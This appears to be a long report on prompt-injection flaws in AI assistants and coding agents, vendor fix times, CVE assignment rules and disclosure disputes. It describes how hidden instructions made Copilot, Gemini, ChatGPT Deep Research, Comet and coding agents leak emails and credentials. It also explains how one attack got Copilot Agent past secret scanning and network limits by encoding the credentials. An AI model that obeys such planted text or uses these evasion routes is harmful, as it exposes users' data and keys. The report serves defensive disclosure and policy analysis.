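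Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack that made GitHub's Copilot Chat leak private code. GitHub routes outside images through its own server and signs each image's address, so an attacker can't create new addresses containing stolen text. The researcher got around this by preparing one signed address for every letter and symbol. Hidden instructions then made Copilot Chat spell out private code as a sequence of invisible images, and the attacker could read the code from the order in which the images loaded.

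GitHub responded by disabling all images in Copilot Chat on 14 August 2025, about two months after the report. Nudge Security dates the public disclosure to 8 October. The change was simple and thorough, but every user lost images in the chat. The hidden instructions could also influence Copilot's code suggestions, which disabling images does not prevent.

In Adam Logue's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, hidden text in a spreadsheet made Copilot search the user's recent emails, encode them and place them in a diagram that looked like a login button. Clicking the button sent the emails to the attacker.

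Logue reported this on 15 August 2025, but Microsoft had trouble reproducing it. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 8 September, after Logue had supplied video evidence. It removed clickable links from the diagrams 18 days later. Confirming the flaw therefore took more than half of the 42 days between the report and this fix. Logue got no bounty because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the programme's scope at the time. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025) covered the flaw on 23 October, so Logue had published by then.

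Google also blocked a way to steal data through Gemini's browsing tool after Tenable reported it. Google had already restricted data theft through images and links, but Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* shows that an attacker could instead have Gemini open a web page whose address contained the user's saved information. Google confirmed receipt of the report within a day but took 50 days to assign a severity, and it announced the fix 13 days later.

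The five fixes that mainly blocked a route for data to leave, including the font channel, took 42, 42, 60, 63 and 140 days, with a median of 60. GeminiJack, the clearest redesign in the table, took about 153 days, and EchoLeak, which involved both kinds of work, took about 120. Redesigns would be expected to take longer, but one example is very little evidence, and the font channel fix also took months. Copilot's restrictions on outside content varied with the product that hosted it, which may have slowed that fix.

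### Other reasons for slow fixes

Microsoft took 135 days to fix Reprompt, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, even though one of its weaknesses sounds easy to repair. The attack began when the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link, which filled in and submitted a prompt. Copilot had a safeguard against putting private data in web requests, but it protected only the first request. The attack got past it by telling Copilot to do everything twice (Varonis, *Reprompt*, 2026).

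The attacker's server could then send Copilot further instructions based on its earlier answers, such as asking for the user's location and then the subject of the last conversation. This continued after the victim had closed the chat. According to BeyondMachines, the flaw was reported on 31 August 2025 and patched on 13 January 2026. Ars Technica published *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) the next day.

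Varonis recommends that vendors keep safeguards active across repeated and follow-up requests. If Microsoft did this, it may have had to change how Copilot handles whole conversations, which would help explain the delay. But Varonis gives no dates between the report and the patch, so Microsoft may just as well have finished the work early and waited, or started late.

Google was slow for different reasons to fix Tenable's search personalisation flaw, which let a malicious web page plant instructions in the victim's search history. Google rolled back the vulnerable model to reduce the immediate risk, but continued to work on mitigations. Rolling back a model can be much quicker than training it to resist an attack, but users lose whatever the newer model did better. When Tenable published on 25 July 2025, 112 days after its report, Google had still not finished hardening related features.

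Google took 92 days to address a flaw in BigQuery and changed very little. An attacker could share a data report with an AI assistant attached and hide instructions in the assistant's settings. If the victim typed even a greeting, the assistant copied the victim's private data into the shared report. The attacker could then retrieve the data, even after the interface showed them a message that saving had failed. Google rated the flaw's severity S1, but Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* lists the solution as a warning to users.

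A warning may stop a careful user from opening an untrusted report, but it's unclear how users would know which reports to distrust, because the hidden instructions made a malicious assistant look harmless.

Instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could take over Perplexity's Comet browser when a user asked it to summarise the page. In Brave's demonstration, Comet collected the victim's email address and a one-time login code from their Gmail, then posted both as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could use them to take over the victim's Perplexity account.

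Perplexity made its first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete a day later. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August 2025, and Brave published a week later. Chaikin and Sahib later added in *Agentic Browser Security* that further tests showed Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Perplexity's 19 days are the shortest time to fix in the table, but the fix was incomplete.

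Brave found a related problem on 1 October. When a user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet also followed instructions written in nearly invisible text inside images, PPC Land reported. Blocking hidden text in web pages would not have stopped this, because Comet read the words from a picture.

### Promised response times and actual ones

Vendors that make promises about timing usually say how soon they will respond to a report. Figures from Piao and colleagues imply that about 40% of the 168 policies they examined include such a promise. CISA and its partners suggest responding within two to three business days.

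Nine of the cases in the table record when the vendor first responded:

| Flaw | First recorded response from the vendor | Days to response | Days to fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search personalisation | Google confirms receipt | 1 | 112 |
| Browsing tool | Google confirms receipt | 1 | 63 |
| CurXecute | Cursor merges a patch | 1 | 22 |
| Comet | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and attempts a fix | 2 | 19 |
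| Font channel | Microsoft opens a case | 2 | 140 |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce acknowledges the report | 3 | 42 |
| Shared canvas in BigQuery | Google assigns a severity | 7 | 92 |
| GeminiJack | Google confirms receipt | ~61 | ~153 |
| ShadowLeak | OpenAI acknowledges the flaw | 77 | ~48 |

Six of the nine responses came within three days, so vendors mostly followed the official advice. But those same six flaws took between 19 and 140 days to fix, so a vendor's promise to reply quickly is almost no help in predicting when it will fix a flaw. The replies also differed in substance. Cursor had already written a patch by the time Google had only confirmed receiving a report.

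Unusually, OpenAI fixed the ShadowLeak flaw before acknowledging it. The security company Radware had found that an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send personal details from the user's inbox to an attacker. Because the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, neither the user's browser nor an employer's network monitoring would have detected the leak.

Radware reported this flaw on 18 June 2025 through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, which passed it to OpenAI the next day. According to Radware's timeline, reproduced in *ShadowLeak* (Paganini, 2025), OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers. OpenAI acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Counting to that date would make the time to fix 77 days instead of about 48, and would raise the median for all 14 cases to 70 days.

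A vendor's forecast for a particular fix is not very reliable either. Google told Tenable in February 2026 that it planned to release the BigQuery fix by 6 March, and repeated the date three weeks later. It released the fix, a warning, on 18 March, 12 days late. For the search personalisation flaw, Google asked on 1 July 2025 to delay publication by 48 hours, then on 11 July asked for two more weeks.

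Salesforce's security team tells researchers that it does not provide timelines for fixes, although the company fixed ForcedLeak faster than the median vendor in the table.

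## When does a flaw in an AI product get a CVE?

A flaw in an AI product can get a CVE on the same terms as any other software flaw. It has to affect security, and someone has to intend to make it public. Since 2024, the CVE Program has barred CNAs from refusing a CVE only because a flaw involves AI or a cloud service. But the vendor usually decides first, and most of the rules on when to assign a CVE are recommendations, so even a flaw that the vendor rates as critical can go without one.

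### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's current rules for CNAs took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (whether people can use the system when they need it). The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one.

Under this definition, the weakness can lie in code or in how a model treats text. If hidden text in a CV makes Shortlist book an interview the recruiter never asked for, the attacker has changed someone's calendar without permission, which harms integrity. A chatbot that writes a rude poem for its own user doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. CNAs should not treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability.

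Another rule, which matters a great deal for prompt injection, is that CNAs should not normally assign a CVE for bypassing an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or blocking attacks. Classifiers that look for malicious instructions are imperfect in this way, so a new wording that gets past one is probably not a vulnerability by itself. The rule has exceptions for methods that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific flaws in how a vendor built them. It also seems to cover only the bypass, so if the new wording lets an attacker read someone's email, the CNA still has to consider whether the product should have allowed that.

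Once a CNA has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope, it should assign a CVE if the flaw is public or likely to become public. It doesn't have to wait for a fix. It should also disclose the flaw and assign a CVE if the flaw could cause significant harm or anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess their own risk. The rules use "should" for recommendations rather than requirements, so a vendor can disregard this advice without necessarily breaking them.

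CNAs must not assign a CVE to a flaw that they expect to stay secret, and every CVE record must link to a public page about the flaw. A vendor that prefers to fix a flaw silently therefore has a reason to avoid a CVE.

### Who decides, and how a researcher can appeal

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, has the right of first refusal, meaning the first opportunity to assign a CVE. This reduces the risk that two organisations will give the same flaw different numbers, and the vendor generally knows its product best. But it also lets a company judge a complaint about its own product.

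The programme limits this power in a few ways. Other CNAs should accept a vendor's conclusion that a vulnerability exists, but no rule tells them to accept its conclusion that there isn't one. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort should assign the CVE. And researchers can take a refusal elsewhere, by a route that depends on whether the flaw is already public:

| Situation | Next step |
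| --- | --- |
| The flaw is public, and the vendor refuses a CVE or doesn't reply within 72 hours | A Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, must decide whether there is a vulnerability |
| The flaw is private, and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability | The researcher uses the programme's dispute procedure |
| The flaw is private, and the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't assign a CVE | The researcher can ask a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that other CNAs don't |

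Suppose Noor publishes her Shortlist attack on a Monday morning and asks the vendor, a CNA, for a CVE. If she hears nothing by Thursday morning, she can go to the vendor's Root. If the Root agrees with her, it must have another CNA assign the CVE within 72 hours of learning about the refusal, so she could have it by Sunday. These time limits apply only once the flaw is public, so publishing strengthens her position, but customers would read about the attack before it had a CVE.

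If Shortlist's vendor were not a CNA, Noor could ask MITRE for a CVE. MITRE is the non-profit that runs the programme and acts as a CNA of last resort. It accepts requests from researchers when a vendor can't be reached or is unwilling to request one, as long as the claim is new and valid. MITRE reports that disputes are more common after a CVE record appears, for example because a vendor without a security process learns of it late.

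Since the August revision, researchers no longer need to start a dispute when a vendor agrees that a vulnerability exists but won't assign a CVE. A CNA must also now offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict disclosure, or it loses its right of first refusal. That requirement could affect AI vendors that take reports mainly through a bounty platform, if the bounty's terms stop researchers from publishing.

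### What the programme has said about AI

The CVE Program's 2024 rules bar a CNA from using the type of technology as the *sole* basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE. A vendor can still refuse because customers don't need to act or because it sees no security impact. Notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop list technology-neutral assignment among the three biggest changes in those rules, but their summary, "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", is broader than the rule.

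The CVE programme also has an AI working group, which has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get CVEs. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the programme's governing body, the draft covers prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* similarly argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data resemble vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition when only a model is at fault. In Noor's case, this would put the CVE on Shortlist, whose developers let the model book interviews without confirmation. That seems right, because Shortlist's developers can remove the danger and its customers are the people who need to know about it.

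Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Nvidia are all CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) for their own products. The CVE programme publishes each CNA's scope in its list of partners, so a researcher can check which CNA gets to decide first whether a flaw in a given product receives a CVE. Companies known mainly for their models have had a smaller role. In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then led vulnerability coordination at CISA, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of such companies.

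The programme's first step in that direction mostly concerns flaws that AI companies find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies become CNAs as researchers for a six-month trial. They must provide reproducible evidence, and a person must validate each finding. They may not assign a CVE to a flaw in a product whose vendor is a CNA. For other vendors' products, they can assign one after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

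Companies in the trial should give a CVE to every flaw they publicly disclose that meets the programme's criteria, whatever its severity. But the role is for research, so an AI company would still need a vendor's scope to get the first chance to decide whether a flaw in its own chatbot gets a CVE.

### CVEs for hosted services

Vendors used to reserve CVEs mostly for flaws that customers had to fix themselves. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would also issue them for critical flaws in its cloud services when customers have nothing to install or change. Google Cloud adopted the same threshold in November 2024. The CVE Board has discussed these under the name "no-action CVEs".

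The programme's rules treat hosted services much like other products and contain no severity threshold. If every product listed in a CVE record exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must add an "exclusively-hosted-service" tag. Customers' software can use the tag to separate these records from records of flaws that need a patch.

Under the two companies' policies, a flaw in a hosted product needn't get a CVE if it is rated just below critical, even if it could cause significant harm and the CVE programme therefore recommends one. The vendor decides what counts as critical. This may explain why some of the flaws described earlier have no known CVE. An unrelated flaw in Gemini Enterprise has a CVE, so the product isn't exempt, but Google may not have considered the erased memories critical.

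### Three hijacked coding agents

The security engineer Aonan Guan made coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak credentials by putting instructions in places where any outsider might be able to write. All three companies paid for the reports, but none assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

The agents work on GitHub, where developers store code in repositories. People open pull requests to propose changes to the code and issues to report problems. A repository's owner can have GitHub run an automated job, called an action, whenever someone opens either one. If the job includes an AI agent, the agent reads the new text as part of its task. The same job often has access to the owner's credentials, including the key used to bill the owner for the model.

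Guan first tested Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Instructions in a pull request's title made the agent run commands, find the credentials and post them in a public comment as though they were a security finding. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own key after reading text that imitated a trusted part of its instructions.

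GitHub's Copilot Agent was better protected. GitHub removed credentials from the environment where the agent ran commands, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network connections. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) explains how he got past all three. The agent could still get the credentials by inspecting other programs on the same machine. It encoded them so that the scanner wouldn't recognize them, then saved them to GitHub itself, which the network rules had to allow. The attack required a developer to assign the issue to Copilot, but the developer wouldn't see the attacker's instructions, because they were in a comment that GitHub doesn't display.

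Not every repository with one of these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds credentials from jobs triggered by pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository, but some owners change that setting.

Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, asked whether the method could also steal GitHub credentials. When Guan confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100 in November. GitHub at first closed its report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan objected, using Copilot's code to show that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March 2026. Guan published on 15 April.

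| Vendor | Award | Vendor's position | What the vendor changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $100 | Critical, but the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | A known "architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

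The Next Web reported that Google's payment was undisclosed, but Guan gives the amount, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* confirms it.

Guan told SecurityWeek that neither Google's change nor Anthropic's fixed the underlying problem. Google's agent kept the same tools. Anthropic blocked the command he had used, but he argues that other commands can get the same information. He says Anthropic should have allowed only the tools a security review needs. Microsoft also found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, a related product, could expose credentials when it processed untrusted content.

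Anthropic's strongest argument against a CVE is probably its statement about the product's design. If Anthropic never promised that the agent would withstand prompt injection, an attacker who hijacks it arguably hasn't violated any security policy. But the CVE definition includes implicit policies, and most people who install a security reviewer would expect it not to publish their keys. Anthropic's own rating of 9.4 also makes it hard to deny that the flaw could cause significant harm.

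GitHub has a better argument, because its filter and scanner could count as imperfect protections, and bypassing those doesn't normally qualify for a CVE. However, the filter covered the agent's commands but left the credentials in other programs that those commands could inspect. This looks like a specific flaw in how GitHub built the protection, which is one of the exceptions. The rules don't exempt limitations that the vendor already knew about.

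The vendors made these decisions before the August 2026 revision, but the rules already banned refusing a CVE only because AI was involved. Guan doesn't mention asking a Root to review the refusals, which he or anyone else could have done once the flaws were public. The missing CVEs therefore don't show that the programme considered the attacks ineligible.

Some flaws in Anthropic's products do get CVEs. The Next Web mentions three in the company's Git MCP server, a tool that lets AI assistants work with repositories. Anthropic has since hired Cerkovnik from CISA as its head of vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek, and she might well change how the company handles the next report like Guan's.

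### Why SearchLeak was both critical and medium

SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, got a CVE, but its severity ratings seem to contradict each other. An attacker could put instructions for Copilot in a link to Microsoft's own website and send it to someone. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched their email and put what it found in the address of an image.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes two conventional bugs that let an attacker extract data from Copilot. Copilot sanitized its answers only after it finished writing them, but the browser loaded images while the answer was still appearing. Microsoft allowed images from its search engine, Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch an address on the attacker's server. The stolen text could include login codes that were still valid.

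Varonis and Microsoft both called SearchLeak critical. Microsoft's 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), also gives it a CVSS base score of 6.5, which is medium. The two ratings can differ because Microsoft assigns its severity label by judgement, while CVSS calculates a score from eight fixed inputs. The table shows Microsoft's choice for each input and the value CVSS version 3.1 gives that choice.

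| Input | Choice for SearchLeak | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | Network: the attacker can be anywhere | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low: no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Required: the victim clicks a link | 0.62 |
| Scope | Unchanged: the harm stays within the vulnerable system | – |
| Confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
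| Integrity | None | 0 |
| Availability | None | 0 |

The first four values determine how easy the flaw is to exploit, and the last three its impact. Scope determines which version of the formula applies. For SearchLeak:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

The sum is 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5. (Microsoft also gives a temporal score of 5.7, which is lower because an official fix existed and nobody had shown a working exploit in public.)

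Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored one input differently. On 8 June they chose "none" for user interaction, according to the change log in CVEFeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). This raises that input's value from 0.62 to 0.85 and the overall score to 7.5 (high). The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) reports both scores. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* says the database also gave 6.5, but the change log contradicts this.

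Microsoft's choice fits the attack better, since the victim had to click a link. The analysts may have assumed the worst because they had little information. Microsoft's description doesn't mention the link, and Varonis didn't publish the details until 15 June.

Other hosted Copilot flaws show how much these inputs matter. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records one, CVE-2026-26164, that needed no user interaction and scored 7.5. Lutra Security also lists CVE-2026-24299, which covers Rehberger's attacks on Copilot. Microsoft rated their complexity as high, so they scored only 5.3. All the other inputs in these scores are the same:

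| Flaw | Attack complexity | User interaction | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-26164 | Low | None | 7.5 |
| SearchLeak, scored by the US database | Low | None | 7.5 |
| SearchLeak, scored by Microsoft | Low | Required | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-24299 | High | Required | 5.3 |

Both inputs are hard to judge for AI products. An attack has low complexity if the attacker can expect it to work repeatedly, but an injection like Noor's might work only one time in five. It is unclear whether asking the assistant an ordinary question counts as user interaction. Aim Security called EchoLeak a zero-click attack, although the victim had to ask such a question.

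Choosing better inputs wouldn't have given SearchLeak a critical CVSS score. In this version of CVSS, an attack that harms only confidentiality can score at most 8.6, even if it needs no click and the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable system, and critical scores start at 9.0. So an attack that copies someone's whole mailbox can't be critical unless it also changes something or stops something working. The same ceiling applies to an attack that only changes data, such as planting a false memory.

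Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but its classification for AI flaws would have made it important, one level lower, because the victim had to click. Microsoft may have rated it higher because of the two conventional bugs or the amount of data within reach. If Microsoft had followed the classification, its cloud policy would not have called for a CVE.

### Does a CVE help users of installed software?

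The case for a CVE is strongest when customers control which version they run. Owners of GitHub repositories often pin an action to one version, so that nobody can change the code without their knowledge. An owner who pinned Claude Code Security Review before Anthropic blocked the command would keep running the old version. If the flaw had a CVE, a scanner that covers such actions could alert the owner, who would otherwise have to come across Guan's post or notice the change in Anthropic's documentation.

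The CVE would have needed a careful advisory. If the advisory had listed Anthropic's new version as fixed, owners might have updated and stopped worrying, although Guan believed that a modified attack would still work. Telling owners to limit the agent's tools and credentials would have been more useful, because that also protects against attacks worded differently. CNAs can assign a CVE when no full fix exists, and a new one if a fix proves incomplete.

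The argument that customers don't need to do anything hardly applies here. Publicity could help attackers while old versions are still in use, but that only justifies delaying an advisory, and even a delay made little sense after 15 April, when attackers could read Guan's public explanation.

### Does a CVE help users of hosted services?

A CVE for a hosted service is of almost no use to a scanner. Lutra Security's records of the two Copilot flaws, for example, give only a dash for the affected version. Such CVEs may also waste customers' time. If a security team spent five minutes on each of 1,000 such records a year, it would spend about 83 hours on flaws that vendors had already fixed. The hosted-service tag reduces the wasted time by letting teams filter the records or read them less urgently.

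But fixing the server doesn't undo an earlier theft. GitHub could change Copilot Agent for everyone at once, yet an owner might still need to replace stolen credentials. Guan advises owners to check whether issues they assigned to Copilot contained hidden comments. Varonis recommends that companies look for Copilot links containing suspicious instructions. A customer who learns of SearchLeak could search old logs for those links and find out whether anyone had clicked one.

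Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak gave customers much less help than this. Microsoft said that there was no action to take and that the CVE's purpose was "to provide further transparency". It didn't say when the exposure began or what traces an attack would leave. Its titles and descriptions for SearchLeak and CVE-2026-24299 are identical, although the attacks worked differently and Microsoft fixed them months apart. The CVE programme recommends that each record contain enough information to distinguish the flaw from similar ones. A CVE for a hosted service is useful to customers mainly if its advisory explains what happened.

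The objection is more persuasive when the vendor itself found the flaw in a hosted product and can confirm from complete logs that nobody exploited it. Customers would then have nothing to install, replace or investigate. A CVE would still let researchers count the flaw and compare vendors, but a summary in an annual security report might do that almost as well.

### One technique in hundreds of products

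Vendors could also object that prompt injection affects almost every product built on a language model, so CVEs for it would flood the catalogue. The programme already has a rule for flaws that come from using another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use the functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE. If there is no secure way, the products share one CVE. When a CNA is unsure, it should assign separate CVEs.

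The developers of the three agents Guan attacked could have used the model more safely by withholding the credentials or the tools that exposed them. The agents also needed separate fixes, so three CVEs would have been reasonable. A different wording of the same attack wouldn't need another CVE if the same fix stopped both.

A misleading summary is harder to handle. If a model reads an untrusted contract, developers can't guarantee that hidden text won't influence the summary. Under the rule, every product that summarises documents might therefore share one CVE. That CVE would stay open for years and wouldn't help customers decide which product to avoid, so CNAs have good reason to reserve CVEs for cases where a particular product gave the model too much access.

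If 500 AI products each got a CVE for the same technique, the feared surge in records would add only about half a percent to the more than 100,000 CVEs published this year. The most useful of those records would be the ones for installed products, because their users can't rely on the vendor to apply the fix.

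## What happens when a vendor rejects or ignores a report?

When a vendor won't fix a flaw, the researcher can contest the decision, ask an outsider to intervene or publish the details anyway. Publication can get a silent vendor to answer, but it has rarely changed the decision of a vendor that considers the behaviour intended.

Reports fail in four main ways. The researcher may find no usable way to submit the report, or the vendor may not reply, dismiss the flaw as intended behaviour, or say that someone else should fix it. One report can fail in several of these ways, as Mindgard's report to Cursor did.

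### No usable channel: Tenable and OpenAI

In late 2024, ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT couldn't see the user's memories, presumably to protect them from hostile text on a page. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a way around this separation. An attacker only had to leave instructions in a comment under a popular article. If a reader then asked ChatGPT to summarise the article, SearchGPT could repeat the instructions to ChatGPT, allowing the attacker to plant memories or steal existing ones.

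Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December and got an automatic reply pointing to the bounty platform Bugcrowd. On 30 December OpenAI directed Tenable to Bugcrowd twice more, the second time after Tenable had explained that it could not use the platform. OpenAI wrote that its bounty programme was "the only way for us to assist you". Later that day, another OpenAI staff member told Tenable that the address it was using was correct, so Tenable sent the full report.

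OpenAI added someone to the conversation on 3 January 2025. Tenable asked for updates six times between 12 January and 16 March, and its timeline records no answer. Tenable published its advisory while the flaw was still unpatched.

Tenable doesn't explain why it couldn't use Bugcrowd. Tenable routinely publishes advisories, and bounty terms often restrict what participants may publish, so that is the most likely obstacle. Radware was able to report ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by also accepting unpaid reports by email, without bounty terms.

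### No reply: Mindgard and Cursor

The security company Mindgard found a flaw in the Windows version of Cursor that involved no language model. When Cursor opened a project, it searched for Git, the program developers use to track changes to code, and the search included the project's own folder. If that folder contained a program named git.exe, Cursor ran it without asking, and ran it again at intervals while the project stayed open. A developer who downloaded a stranger's code just to read it could end up running the stranger's program.

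Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives a dated record of its attempts to get this fixed, up to its own publication on 14 July 2026:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard emails the report to Cursor's security address |
| 18 December | Mindgard asks Cursor to confirm receipt |
| 13 January 2026 | Mindgard asks publicly on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor |
| 15 January | Cursor's security chief replies, and Mindgard resubmits the report through HackerOne |
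| 16 January | Mindgard contests the report's closure as out of scope; HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens it |
| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the details |
| 16 February to 1 April | Mindgard asks for news four times and gets none |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes |

Cursor promises to acknowledge reports within five business days, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its first real reply to Mindgard took 31 days. Cursor's security chief blamed an automated system that failed to invite Mindgard to the company's private bounty programme. Mindgard waited 211 days after its report to publish, more than twice the common 90-day window.

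Cursor was handling reports from other researchers during this time. On 13 February it published an advisory for a different Git-related flaw, which the security company Novee had reported. Three days later Mindgard asked about its own report and got no reply.

Cursor responded publicly the day after Mindgard published its report. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner". But it maintained that the flaw was outside its bounty's scope, arguing that customers share responsibility for security and decide which repositories to open. It also described the risk as narrow, since the attack needed Windows and a file with a specific name.

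But the attacker chooses the file's name, so that condition protects nobody. The argument about responsibility is also weak, because developers often open unfamiliar code to find out whether they can trust it. Other companies have treated this kind of flaw as a vulnerability. In 2020, Git Credential Manager Core also ran a planted git.exe, and its developers fixed the flaw under a CVE.

Cursor's more practical answer was Workspace Trust, a setting that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. This only helps if Cursor checks for trust before it runs anything from the folder, and Mindgard hadn't tested that. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) described a separate Cursor flaw in which commands ran before the check. Cursor fixed that flaw in three days and then closed the report as "informative", a label that usually means no action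 is necessary. Counting closed reports as refusals would therefore wrongly include this one.

Cursor's competitors were no quicker with the same weakness. Another security company, Cymulate, had found it in several coding tools and published its results on 4 June, when none of these vendors had shipped a fix:

| Product | Vendor's response to Cymulate |
| --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Paid a bounty, then downgraded the flaw to low severity |
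| Gemini CLI | Accepted the report as valid |
| OpenAI's Codex app | Closed it as "Not Applicable" |
| Cursor CLI | Closed it as informative after eight days |

OpenAI reasoned that someone who can replace git.exe already controls the computer. But the attacker Cymulate described didn't need to replace the real Git, only to put a second program with that name in a folder the victim would download. Contesting a closure is worthwhile when the vendor has misunderstood the attack like this. Mindgard got its own report reopened within a day.

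### Refused as intended behaviour: HiddenLayer and Google

In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that hidden text in an email could make Gmail's Gemini assistant produce phishing messages. When the recipient asked about a holiday booking, Gemini's reply included a false warning that their password was compromised and directed them to the attacker's website to change it.

HiddenLayer then hid instructions in the speaker notes of a Google Slides presentation, and Gemini wrote a poem instead of a summary. A document shared from another account could also manipulate Gemini's answers in Google Drive. In *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, Martin and Yeung (2024) report that Google closed the Gmail report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Google gave a similar answer about Slides and added that it already knew of the problem.

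Google had a point in a narrow sense, because Gemini is supposed to read emails and use their contents in its answers. But presumably nobody at Google intended Gemini to present a stranger's fake password warning as its own. "Known limitation" would have been a more accurate label and would have made it clear to users that the danger was real.

HiddenLayer's phishing attack might still not qualify for Google's AI bounty. The phishing category requires lasting content that other users see, and the false warning appeared only in one person's assistant.

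In October 2025, the month its AI bounty opened, Google rejected another report about hidden text. The researcher had hidden instructions in emails and calendar invitations, using characters that Gemini can read but people can't see. Google dismissed this as social engineering (a trick played on the user) and left users to protect themselves, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025). Users would find that hard, because they can't see the instructions.

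Google tells researchers it may close a report because the impact is too small and it has decided to accept the risk. It asks researchers who disagree to add their reasons to the same report, and promises to consider them and reply. For an attack like HiddenLayer's, the most useful addition would probably be evidence of a consequence that Google pays for, such as stolen data.

### Passed to someone else: the Model Context Protocol

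Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data. One connection method, called STDIO, lets an application start a tool on the same computer with a command and then exchange text with it. Anthropic's software libraries run whatever command the application gives them. If the command doesn't start a real MCP tool, the library returns an error, but only after running the command.

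This is dangerous when an application lets outsiders influence the command. OX Security reports in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that it ran commands on six live platforms and got a harmless test tool into 9 of 11 MCP directories, where developers look for tools to install.

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and asked it to change the libraries. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author also promotes a security tool for AI agents, collects the replies that OX got from Anthropic and four others. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many models, described its own response in a separate post:

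| Organisation | Role | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Created the protocol | The design is "a secure default" |
| FastMCP | Makes an MCP library | The specification works this way, so it isn't a vulnerability |
| LangChain | Makes a framework for AI applications | Application developers must check untrusted input |
| Google | Makes Gemini CLI | Known issue, with no fix planned soon |
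| Cursor | Makes a coding application | Users must approve the change themselves |
| LiteLLM | Makes an AI application | Fixed the flaw in its own product |

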